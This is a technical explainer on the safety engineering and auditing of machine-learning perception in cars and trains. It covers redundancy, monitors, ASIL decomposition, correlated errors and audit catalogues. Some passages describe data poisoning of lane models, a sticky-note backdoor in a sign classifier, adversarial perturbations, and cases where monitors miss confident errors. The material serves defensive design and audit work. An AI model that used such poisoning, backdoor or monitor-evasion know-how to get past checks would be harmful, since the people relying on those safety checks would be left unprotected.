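Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One component can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

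At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs an additional set of requirements, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate set for Class III. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for any class. A team that can't justify using a network inside the safety function may therefore still be able to use it outside that function.

This makes level D attractive, and teams may claim it too readily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Operators can use the forecast to act early. If the hydrogen becomes concentrated enough to burn, a conventional emergency shutdown acts without the AI.

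Flehmig and colleagues rate the forecast as level D. But the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC gives a change in how often a safety system has to act as its example of level C. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown.

### Three architectural patterns

ISO/IEC describe three ways to contain an ML component's errors:

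| Pattern | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A monitor detects a problem and switches to a simpler function without AI, or switches the power off | A monitor that notices the problem in time, and a backup that is safe in that situation |
| Supervision | A separate function keeps the ML component's output within safe limits | Limits that engineers can specify without the ML component |
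| Redundancy | Several ML components do the same task, and a voter combines their outputs | Components that rarely make the same error |

A design can use one pattern or combine them. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft, recommended redundancy when neither a backup nor safe limits are available. This is often the case for perception, because engineers can't write a simple rule for whether an image contains a pedestrian.

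A monitor can examine the ML component's input, output or internal state. An input monitor checks for images unlike the training data. An output monitor compares the result with known limits, which it can adapt to the situation, or with another model's result. An internal monitor measures how strongly parts of the network respond or how uncertain the result is. Some monitors are themselves trained models, such as a smaller network that predicts when the main one is likely to be wrong. Engineers then have to show that the two networks are independent enough, because a monitor trained on the same mislabelled images may miss the same errors.

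### Splitting an ASIL between two parts

ASIL decomposition replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones that may each have a lower ASIL. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the splits in the middle column. The last column gives the remaining option, in which one part keeps the full level and the other needs only ordinary good practice (QM).

| Original level | Both parts carry an ASIL | One part carries the full ASIL |
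|---|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) | D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) | C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) | B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | – | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. The last column shows the usual route for an ML component with a conventional monitor. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) assign the original ASIL to the monitor and treat the ML component as not safety-related.

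Before the team may assign an ML component a lower ASIL, it has to show that each of the two parts could meet the original requirement by itself, that neither part's failure spreads to the other, and that no common cause is likely to disable both. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both parts keep the original ASIL if they are not independent enough.

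Each part must be sufficient by itself, which rules out many convenient monitors. For example, a monitor might allow emergency braking only if the radar also reports an object ahead. This would prevent the car from braking for a shadow, but not for a traffic cone, so the radar check alone can't meet the requirement to brake only for pedestrians.

A second full pedestrian detector might be sufficient. If the car brakes only when both detectors agree, either one can prevent ghost braking, and the team could split that hazard's ASIL D into B(D) + B(D). But the car then fails to brake if either detector misses a pedestrian. The detectors aren't redundant for that hazard, so each has to meet its full ASIL B, which leaves both detectors at ASIL B overall.

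*ASIL Decomposition* (2013) notes that decomposition is meant for systematic failures and doesn't lower the requirements for random hardware failures. By contrast, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a measure against random hardware faults, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023). The same pair of detectors could therefore count as protection against a training error in a car but not in a train.

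### The cost of a shared cause

If two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. If instead a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as fog, that makes both channels fail, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.0009², or about 0.0001. In a million encounters, the pair would miss about 100 obstacles instead of one.

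Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general approximation:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is each channel's failure probability and ρ is the correlation between the channels' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the channels always fail together. When ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates, so reducing p by a factor of ten reduces the probability of joint failure by a factor of only about ten, not a hundred.

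A third channel may also help less than expected. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the beta-binomial distribution as one way to model dependent sensor errors. If each channel fails with probability p = 0.001 and the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is about one in 54,000, compared with one in a billion if they fail independently. If the shared cause is fog that blinds all three, the third channel adds almost no protection.

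Percentages can make this loss look small. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the expected reliability gain that voting achieves. By the same calculation, the two channels above achieve 90% of the gain they would have if independent, even though they fail together 100 times as often as independent channels would.

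The amount of testing a team needs also depends on whether it can assume that the channels fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together at most once in a million cases, a team could test the pair on about three million cases without a joint failure. If it could assume independence, about 3,700 error-free cases for each channel would be enough. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. A team can save this effort only if it has another good reason to believe the channels are independent.

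### Whether trained models fail independently

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and objects in photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the starting parameters. They also trained five networks on digits, each seen from a different angle.

| Networks compared | Correlation between errors |
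|---|---|
| Letters, same training data | 0.71 |
| Letters, separate training data | 0.57–0.58 |
| Photographs, same training data | 0.73–0.74 |
| Photographs, separate training data | 0.65–0.66 |
| Digits, each network with a different view | 0.24 on average |

Separate training data made the networks' failures more independent, while different architectures and starting parameters made almost no difference. For every pair of networks trained on letters or photographs, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the two failed independently. Some images are hard, so networks can fail on them together even if they share no training data.

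Using different views of an input reduced shared errors much more than using different networks on the same view. With five networks looking at the same letter, each was wrong about 9% of the time, and all five were wrong about 4% of the time. With five views of a digit, the average error was 25%, but all five were wrong only 3% of the time. These are toy datasets, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the results suggest that adding a second sensor helps more than adding a second network on the same camera.

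Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. Mild pressure improved the combined accuracy of two networks by almost one percentage point. Stronger pressure lowered the correlation further but made the individual networks much worse.

#### Shared pre-trained parts

The best recent measurements of shared errors come from language models, which answer far more varied questions than a detector does. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one of which probably builds on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the figure was 99.87%. A carmaker that buys detectors from two suppliers may therefore not know that both started from the same pre-trained network.

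More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for perception, improving both channels will reduce joint failures by less than the formula predicts for a fixed ρ.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

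#### Shared labels and specifications

Separate teams don't guarantee independence either. Knight and Leveson's classic experiment found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment that also found substantial common failures, this time among 48 programs written by five AI coding agents using 23 models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites ambiguities and omissions in the specification as one important source of such failures.

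Labelling rules partly specify what a trained model should do. If annotators for two networks follow the same rule to ignore people sitting on the kerb, both networks will learn to ignore them, even if different developers train them on different images. ISO/IEC therefore list separate labelling rules among the ways to make redundant models more diverse, along with different teams, training data, sensors, hardware and formulations of the problem.

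#### Attacks that affect both channels

Data poisoning can make different models' errors almost perfectly correlated. Using 20 poisoned images, Han and colleagues made the same two cones mislead four different types of lane model. If a carmaker bought poisoned data like this and trained two of these models on it, the cones would mislead both at once, despite their different architectures.

Adversarial perturbations can also transfer between models, but the measured rates vary widely. Traffic signs altered to fool public detectors also fooled production cars in only 6.67% of tests. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for unseen detectors. If half the alterations that fool one channel also fool a second, adding the second channel only halves the attacker's success rate. If 6.67% do, it cuts the rate to a fifteenth.

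A safety case needs the rate at which one alteration causes errors in both channels of the same car, which neither figure measures. An attacker who knows about both channels can also design an attack that works on both. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 study of physical attacks that hide an object from camera and lidar at the same time.

#### Different sensors

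Glare can blind a camera while radar still measures distance correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines the sensors' readings. It can also fail when bad weather coincides with a worn or slightly displaced sensor, because the resulting errors may look like ordinary clutter.

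Engineers can look for such weaknesses in recorded drives. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures where camera and lidar detectors disagree, object by object. Disagreement helps find one sensor's errors, but it can't reveal an object that both sensors missed. Finding those objects requires labels from another source.

### An obstacle detector for freight trains

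Gleirscher and colleagues show how much a safety argument can depend on redundant components failing independently. Their design for a driverless freight train pairs a neural network with conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the train treats the track as blocked. Hidden obstacles may cause at most one dangerous miss per ten million hours.

Each channel is assumed to miss 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a pair misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. With two obstacles or periods of degraded data a day, that is about 1.3 dangerous misses per 10,000 hours, more than 1,000 times the limit. The design therefore combines three such pairs and stops the train unless all three agree. This reduces the calculated rate to 3.4 dangerous misses per ten billion hours, almost 300 times lower than the limit.

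This margin would disappear if only one in about 1,300 of a pair's misses also affected the other two pairs. Every channel in the design uses a camera, so a grey object on grey ballast in poor light could easily cause such a shared miss. Gleirscher and colleagues expect that in fog or snow at least one camera would detect that its images had become useless, which would trigger an emergency stop.

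One proposed way to check whether the remaining errors are independent is to compare which pixels each channel relied on, using a chi-squared test. This measures independence only indirectly. Two channels can use different parts of an object and both fail to recognise it, while two good channels may rely on the same pixels because that is where the obstacle is. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, but would again require a very large test set.

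Redundant channels can be useful even when their errors are partly correlated. With an error correlation of 0.25, about the level measured for different views, one pair would miss about 1.1% of obstacles. That is seven times the rate calculated by assuming independence, but about a quarter of the rate for a single channel. The team can take credit for this smaller improvement if it has measured the improvement.

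### Missed errors, false alarms and too little time

A monitor can miss the errors that matter most. ISO/IEC warn that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with confidence, and that a small perturbation can cause this. A second network may not help, because it can make the same errors. Gottschalk and colleagues tested separately trained networks on photographs and found an error correlation of 0.99 in the eighth of images the networks were most certain about, compared with 0.23 in the eighth they were least certain about. Networks probably make few errors on the images they are most certain about, but a monitor that looks for doubt or disagreement will seldom catch those errors.

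The best response to shared causes of failure is to give the monitor different information from the detector, such as radar or a physical limit, and to credit it only with errors it has been shown to catch. If the detector makes a dangerous error in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of these, a dangerous error goes uncaught in one encounter in 10,000. Two channels, each as reliable as the detector, would fail together at the same rate if they shared a tenth of their failures.

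False alarms can be hazardous. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one triggers hard braking, the monitor causes ghost braking. If each one suppresses a detection instead, the car may not brake for a person. SMIRK's anomaly check suppressed detections of construction workers in individual images. Additional channels don't solve this problem. If two independent channels each miss 1% of pedestrians and raise false alarms in 1% of empty scenes, braking when either reports a pedestrian reduces misses to 0.01% but nearly doubles false alarms. Braking only when both report one has the opposite effect.

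To limit the effect of false alarms, engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, or have it respond gently at first. Waiting for three alarms at ten images a second takes an extra 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. The delay may be worthwhile, but false alarms can cluster as detection errors do, so the team has to measure the benefit on continuous recordings.

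A correct alarm may still come too late. ISO/IEC describes a monitor for a moving system as also ensuring that the system can still reach a safe state, since a vehicle can't stop at once. A supervisor can enforce this in advance by limiting speed. Suppose a car has confirmed that the next 50 metres are clear, can brake at 6 m/s², and needs half a second to react. It can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 78 km/h. If the monitor and fallback need one more second, the limit drops to about 62 km/h.

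Such limits protect the car even when the ML component is wrong about everything except what the supervisor checks. They also make the car slower, and if they are too tight, the limiter largely determines how the car behaves and machine learning adds little.

Some products also have no simple safe state. A freight train can usually stop on the track, and a driver-assistance function can hand control back to an attentive driver. But according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a car without an attentive driver to take over has to keep operating after a fault, because switching the function off would leave nobody in control. Its fallback must be able to steer and brake until the car has stopped somewhere safe. If the main perception has failed, the fallback needs another way to find a safe place to stop.

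## How auditors test the AI subsystem and the entire system

Before a new type of car can go on sale, an authority normally has to approve it, and auditors check whether the manufacturer has met the applicable standards. Both need requirements that people outside the development team can test. Three German organisations drew up such requirements for cars that use AI: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF, and TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜVIT), a company that tests IT security. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) presents the project's final results, a catalogue of 50 requirements with test methods and tools. The team tried out three of the requirements on a traffic-sign assistant.

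### The 50 requirements

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) describe a catalogue of requirements. The team selected the parts of existing safety and security standards that were relevant to AI and added requirements for the particular problems of neural networks. The catalogue covers performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the whole lifecycle, but not fairness or privacy.

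Each requirement applies either to the entire system or to the AI subsystem. The team made this split because authorities evaluate a vehicle's components at each step of integration. Von Twickel lists the test methods that the catalogue took from ISO 26262. The last column of the table gives illustrative uses for a traffic-sign assistant:

| Layer | Method from ISO 26262 | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
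| Entire system | Fault injection | Freeze the camera image and see whether the car keeps showing an old speed limit |
| Entire system | Error guessing | Drive behind a lorry with a speed-limit sticker on its back |
| Entire system | Tests from field experience | Repeat situations in which earlier cars showed the wrong sign |
| Entire system | Stress test | Drive through roadworks with dozens of signs |
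| Entire system | Interference and robustness test | Disturb the connection between camera and computer |
| AI subsystem | Requirements-based test | Compare the accuracy for each type of sign with the required figure |
| AI subsystem | Back-to-back comparison of model and code | Give both the same inputs and compare their outputs |

A back-to-back comparison checks that code behaves the same way as an engineer's design, or "model", such as a simulation of a control loop. A trained network has no such design to compare it with, so Alagarswamy and colleagues turned ISO 26262's recommendation for this comparison into a requirement to explain the network's decisions.

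The catalogue also shows how strongly it recommends each requirement at each ASIL, using three symbols from ISO 26262: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for the rest. Alagarswamy and colleagues translate "o" as "not recommended", but in ISO 26262 it means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against a method. An auditor looks up the product's ASIL and selects the requirements marked "++" at that level.

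ASILs work less well for selecting requirements against attacks, because they depend partly on exposure, which doesn't limit an attacker. Alagarswamy and colleagues rated a traffic-sign assistant as simple to attack, but its low ASIL would exempt it from any security requirement that the catalogue highly recommends only at higher ASILs. Auditors should therefore also consult the threat analysis when they choose requirements.

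Auditors use two kinds of test. In a metric-based test, they run the system and compare a measurement with a limit. In an evidence-based test, they inspect documents, code or data. Some requirements need both.

### The trial audit

The team rated ten candidate driving functions for the trial on their relevance to safety, their complexity, how easily someone could attack them, the resources needed to build an example, and how well the results would carry over to other functions. They dropped three because an attack on the AI was unrealistic or very difficult, and four because they typically need larger models and have fewer suitable datasets. That left lane keeping, road-user detection and the traffic-sign assistant. They chose the sign assistant because it was the simplest, although they rated its relevance to safety low and that of the other two high.

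A traffic-sign assistant shows the driver the signs that currently apply. A detector finds each sign in the camera image, software cuts it out, and a classifier identifies its type. Alagarswamy and colleagues built only the classifier. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on a public dataset of 43 classes of German traffic signs. They didn't add altered copies of the images, such as darker or blurred ones, which developers often use to make a network more robust. The classifier correctly identified more than 99% of ordinary test images.

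The assistant can't control the car, but a manufacturer might later use its output to set the car's speed. Alagarswamy and colleagues therefore assumed that it would rate ASIL A. They tested three requirements that the catalogue highly recommends at every level:

| Requirement | Layer | Type of test | Effort to adapt it to a product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Entire system | Metric | Major | Failed |
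| 30: Training, test and evaluation data are independent | AI subsystem | Evidence | Minor | Passed |
| 33: Explanations of the model's decisions help auditors compare it with the intended design | AI subsystem | Both | Minor | Passed |

For each requirement, the auditors first choose any parameters it leaves open and record their choices and reasons. They then describe the procedure, compare the findings with the requirement, and record a verdict of pass or fail.

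### Heavy rain and a digital attack

Requirement 7 doesn't define the performance measure, the worst case or the allowed error. In the first step, Alagarswamy and colleagues chose accuracy as the measure and heavy rain as the worst case, and required more than 90% accuracy. They reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistance function would still be reliable enough at 90%. For the procedure, they used an image-processing library to add artificial rain to images that had not been used to train the classifier. The classifier got 2,031 of 2,580 images right (78.7%), so it failed the test.

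They then repeated the audit with an attack as the worst case. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters each image digitally in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the total change must stay within a set limit. The classifier classified only 552 images (21.4%) correctly and failed again.

With 2,580 images, the margin of error is less than two percentage points, so chance can't explain either result. The limit is much less certain. Alagarswamy and colleagues describe it as an example and say that experts would have to justify it for an actual product. If they had chosen 75%, the same classifier would have passed in the rain. A limit derived from the hazards would also depend on which signs the classifier confuses. Reading a 30 km/h sign as 80 is much more dangerous than reading it as 20, but each counts as one error.

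A classifier can also achieve an acceptable average result while failing completely on some types of sign. If the test set contained 60 images of each of the 43 types, a classifier could misread every image of four types in the rain and still pass. Auditors could prevent this by setting a limit for each type, with stricter limits for the signs that matter most.

The attack result also needs careful interpretation because the attack budget was 0.3. If this applies to brightness values between 0 and 1, as is usual, the attack could change each value by up to 30% of the full range, which people would easily notice. Researchers often allow only about 3% for colour images. The test therefore shows that the classifier fails under a strong perturbation, but not how weak a perturbation would be enough to make it fail. Alagarswamy and colleagues also point out that physical attacks on signs are the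 greater threat in practice, so testing against those is more important.

A passing result would have been harder to interpret than this failure, because another attack might have worked better. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), an earlier case study on traffic signs, calls for more research on attackers who know the defences and on formal verification. Formal verification could prove that no perturbation below a given size changes the result. The study also argues that regulators should make robustness test criteria compulsory.

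### Independent data

The auditors had no parameters to choose for requirement 30. They inspected the source code and found that it split the data into three sets with no images in common. The sets also appeared to come from the same distribution, meaning they contained similar kinds of images in similar proportions, so the auditors gave the requirement a pass.

The sets can have no images in common and still not be independent, because neighbouring frames can end up in different sets. The training images in this dataset come in series of about 30, each showing one physical sign as the car approaches it. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against splitting one recording between sets, but the evidence they report for the pass doesn't include a check for this. An auditor could check quickly by listing which series each set contains.

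Even with perfectly independent datasets, we learn little about conditions that none of them contain. This classifier passed requirement 30 and scored over 99% on ordinary images, but it misclassified more than a fifth of the rainy ones.

### Heat maps

For requirement 33, the auditors had to specify how the classifier should decide, and they required its decision to depend on the sign's figure, colours or shape. They then used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image areas that most influence the decision, and inspected the heat maps for 60 randomly chosen images of each class, 2,580 in total. The classifier passed because the influential areas were in the centre of the images, where the sign is.

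This is weak evidence that the classifier reasons correctly. The images had already been cropped around the sign, so the classifier had little background to rely on. A heat map also shows where the important information is, but not how the network uses it. The classifier has to recognise the first digit to tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, but a warm patch over the middle of the sign would look much the same whether it had learned the digit's shape or some accidental detail of the print.

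The test would probably miss a backdoor too. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* illustrates one that is triggered by a yellow sticky note on a sign. Heat maps of signs without the note may look normal. None of the three requirements in the trial would have reliably revealed such a manipulation.

A more demanding test would change the image and check whether the output changes as it should. Auditors could cover the digit, swap it for another or replace the background. If the classifier still outputs a speed limit of 30 when the 3 is hidden, it is using something other than the digit. This takes more work than looking at heat maps, but it tests the claim directly and gives a figure that auditors can compare with a threshold.

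### From the classifier to the entire system

Requirement 7 applies to the entire system, but the trial tested it on the classifier alone. The rest of the assistant could make the result better or worse.

Suppose the assistant classifies a sign in five images and shows the driver the majority result. If the errors are independent, a classifier that is right 78.7% of the time in the rain gives the correct majority 93% of the time, and the assistant passes. If the same raindrop on the windscreen spoils all five images, voting leaves the figure at 78.7%. If the detector also missed signs, finding only 80% of them in heavy rain, and there was no voting, the assistant would show the correct sign only 63% of the time.

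Some failures don't show up in the classifier's score. BSI warns that attackers can project a traffic sign onto a wall or show one on an electronic billboard. Even if the classifier reads the projected sign correctly, the assistant shows the driver a limit that doesn't exist. To reject the sign, the system needs other information, such as a map or the fact that the sign is on the side of a building.

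The verdict on requirement 7 is therefore best read as a finding about the AI subsystem that the vehicle team has to take into account. To test the entire assistant, auditors would have a car drive past signs in actual rain and count how often it shows the right sign in time, and how often it shows a sign that isn't there. Alagarswamy and colleagues list tests with hardware, test tracks and more complete systems as next steps.

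Other projects have worked on systems closer to a finished product. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) presents a framework for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, with separate controls for data, models, processes and final products, and applies it to an automotive system. For the driverless regional train that Zeller and Schnitzer worked on, TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes how testers derived criteria from existing standards and then assessed an example safety case. This lets auditors examine the argument connecting a component's test results to the train's safety, which the traffic-sign trial left out.

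### The follow-up project

The same three organisations continued with a second project, AIMobilityAudit, which B2B Cyber Security reported would run until September 2024. According to von Twickel, they planned to test more complex systems, apply the requirements to industrial products, find out how well current defences work and write a technical guideline for vehicle approval.

The guideline has probably been published as BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which fits the project's aims and timing. BSI presented it in January 2025 to the *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (GRVA), a United Nations group that prepares vehicle regulations. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the consultancy ADVISORI, also describes the project's result as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria.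 The post mentions no results from tests of industrial systems, so it doesn't show whether the requirements can be used to distinguish a good product from a poor one.

This gap is important because the first trial was an easy test of the method. The network had never been trained on rainy images, so it could be expected to do badly in the rain. A harder test would audit several products with known differences in quality and check whether the verdicts match those differences.

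International rules are also at an early stage. In January 2026, GRVA heard that its informal group on AI was working on definitions and collecting use cases. Canada's representative advised experts not to consider regulation mature enough yet.

### The certification readiness matrix

Some properties of an AI system are much easier to audit than others. To keep track of this, BSI, the TÜV association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI proposed a certification readiness matrix, which Berghoff and colleagues describe in their 2022 white paper. Its rows are the phases of the lifecycle, along with the organisation, the use case and the physical surroundings in which the system operates. Its columns are seven technical aspects:

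| Aspect | What auditors would examine | Readiness in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records of decisions, data, models and operation | Among the highest |
| Risk management | How the organisation finds, ranks and reduces risks | Among the highest |
| Performance | Results on relevant measures | Partly high |
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including data poisoning | Much work still open |
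| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Much work still open |
| Robustness | Resistance to natural variation, such as weather | Much work still open |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand how the system decides | Much work still open |

Each cell gets a score from 0 to 10, where 0 means nobody can yet audit that aspect in that phase and 10 means auditors can examine it fully. The score rates the available audit methods, not the product's quality, so a dangerous car could score 10 for traceability if its manufacturer had documented every bad decision.

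Berghoff and colleagues warn readers not to overrate the scores. They had not yet worked out what a system needs to earn each score, so they relied on experience and intuition. They planned to develop a list of these requirements within a year.

The matrix also looks more favourable than any single application would, because they rated ten talks from an October 2021 workshop and took the highest score for each cell. They wanted to show what was possible in principle. Suppose auditors of a medical device could score 8 for performance but 2 for robustness, while auditors of a car could score 3 and 7. The combined matrix would show 8 and 7, although nobody could audit both aspects well in the same product.

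The broad pattern is still plausible. Auditors can adapt existing methods to check records and risk management, whereas methods for checking a neural network's robustness were still being researched. The traffic-sign trial fits this pattern, since the auditors could check the data split by reading code but needed debatable assumptions to test the worst case. But the trial isn't independent confirmation, because Berghoff, Danos and von Twickel worked on both publications.

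The pattern can also mislead anyone who relies on an audit. If auditors focus on what they can check well, a product may pass most of its requirements because its paperwork is in order. A report that counts two passes and one failure for the traffic-sign assistant would give the wrong impression, because the failed requirement covers whether the assistant works in the rain.

### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

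The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing its own audit catalogue since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Unlike the German team, its auditors have used their catalogue on several AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) divides the catalogue into secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The catalogue applies to any industry and includes subjects that the German one leaves out.

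Its central idea is "functional trustworthiness", which requires:

- a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the situations in which the system will work and how common they are
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
- a statistical test of these requirements on independent samples from the domain

The statistical test is stricter than the comparison in the traffic-sign trial, where any accuracy above 90% counted as a pass. A classifier whose true accuracy is slightly below 90% can score slightly above it by luck. To show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy exceeds 90%, a classifier would need to get about 91% of 2,580 images right. The required score is much higher for small groups, so with only 60 images of stop signs, the classifier could get no more than one wrong.

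But testing on samples from the whole domain can miss a problem that testing against the German worst-case requirement would reveal. Suppose heavy rain makes up 5% of driving, and the classifier is right 79% of the time in heavy rain and 99% of the time in other conditions. Its accuracy over the whole domain is then 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%, well above the limit, even though it fails in the rain. The auditors would find the problem only if the minimum requirements included a separate figure for rain. Random samples from normal operation also provide little evidence about attacks. It is best to combine statistical tests for ordinary conditions with targeted tests for rare or hostile ones.

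Schweighofer and colleagues report four common faults from their audits. The examples in the table apply them to a traffic-sign assistant:

| Fault | Example | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Images of the same physical sign are in both the training and the test data | Trace each image to its recording |
| Inadequate definition of the domain | "German roads", with no mention of night, snow or roadworks | Ask which situations are excluded and how common the others are |
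| Neglected bias | Most images come from cities, so the system does worse on country roads | Calculate results separately for each group |
| No control for drift | Nobody notices when the signs or the camera change | Ask what the manufacturer measures after release, and who acts on it |

The first two faults undermine the test results. Data leakage inflates the score. If the domain is poorly defined, nobody can say what the score applies to, and an auditor can't decide whether a test sample is representative. An audit that checked only whether the reported accuracy was above the limit could miss both faults.

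Drift is a gradual change in the inputs that makes an earlier test result less reliable. A new windscreen coating might alter the colours in the camera image, or a country might introduce a new design for its signs. The classifier itself stays the same, so checking its digital signature can't detect drift. Instead, the manufacturer has to keep collecting samples from the road, have people label them and compare the error rate with the one at approval. To make that comparison, it has to know which version of the model the auditors tested and on which data.

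## The records that link hazards, threats, tests and changes

An audit verdict applies to specific versions of the model, the data it was tested on, and the car it runs in. Traceability means that the manufacturer's records link these versions to hazards. An auditor can start from any hazard and find the data and tests that address it, or start from any dataset or model version and find the hazards it affects.

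According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the automotive standards require developers to trace each requirement through the architecture and code to a test, without gaps. For machine learning, developers must also document the training data, model versions and training process well enough to reproduce them.

### A sample trace table

The table below is for an invented self-driving car with a lane model and a stop-sign detector. It has one row for data poisoning and one for an adversarial perturbation:

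| Lifecycle phase | Layer | Cause | System hazard | Rating | Requirement | Owner | Evidence | Remaining risk | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development: labelling | ML component | Supplier's employee adds cones to images and draws false lanes | Car steers into oncoming traffic | ASIL D; risk value 3 | Nobody changes training data without an independent check | Head of data | Dataset D4 compared with original recordings; lane model L7 scanned for backdoors | Tampering with the originals; a trigger the scan misses | New data or supplier; retraining |
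| Application | Operating context | Stickers on a stop sign | Car doesn't stop at the line | ASIL C; risk value 4 | Car stops for altered signs at every permitted speed | Vehicle safety manager | Attacks on detector S3; driving tests T9 with tracker K2 | Attacks designed around K2; signs missing from the map | New attack; new detector, tracker or braking settings |

Both hazards can kill (S3), and nobody in the car can take over (C3). If the car meets oncoming traffic for more than a tenth of its driving time (E4), the first hazard rates ASIL D. If it approaches stop signs with crossing traffic less often than that (E3), the second rates ASIL C.

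The risk values come from the threat analysis. Restricting access to the images lowers the value for poisoning from 5 to 3. The altered-sign attack requires a month (4 points), expert skills (6), confidential knowledge of the detector (7) and easy access to a sign (1). Its total of 18 points gives it medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

A full table would have many more rows, because each threat needs requirements at several layers. The poisoned lane model, for instance, also needs a row for the limit on how sharply the car may steer, which has a different owner.

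Suppose the labelling firm reports that an employee falsified labels in dataset D4. The manufacturer searches its records for D4 and finds that it was used for lane model L7, which can steer the car into oncoming traffic. The records also show who has to act. If the manufacturer has a list of the cars that run L7, it can also tell which ones to update. An authority investigating a head-on collision would follow the records in reverse, from the hazard to the requirement, the tests, L7 and D4.

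This works only if "D4" always means the same files. Developers can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint for each dataset and model, which changes if anyone alters a single label. They should store these fingerprints with the training settings and the initial parameters. Otherwise, when a pre-trained network turns out to contain a backdoor, nobody can find the models built on it.

A simple program can find hazards without tests, datasets that no requirement mentions, and test results for model L6 in a car that runs L7. But it can't check whether a test suits its requirement. It would accept either an ordinary accuracy test or a comparison with the original recordings in the evidence cell for data poisoning, even though the accuracy test can miss a backdoor that doesn't lower accuracy.

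### From the table to a safety case

A safety case adds the reasoning that connects the cells of a row. In their process for driverless trains, Zeller and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a claim branches into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. For the first row, the argument could go like this:

1. Poisoned training data won't make the car steer into oncoming traffic, because claims 2 and 3 are both true.
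2. Nobody has tampered with dataset D4 unnoticed. The evidence is the comparison with the original recordings. It assumes that the manufacturer stored the originals before the supplier had access to them.
3. If the lane model reports a false lane anyway, the car stays in the correct one. The evidence is a series of driving tests in which engineers feed false lanes to the steering software. It assumes that the map and sensors used for checking don't depend on D4.

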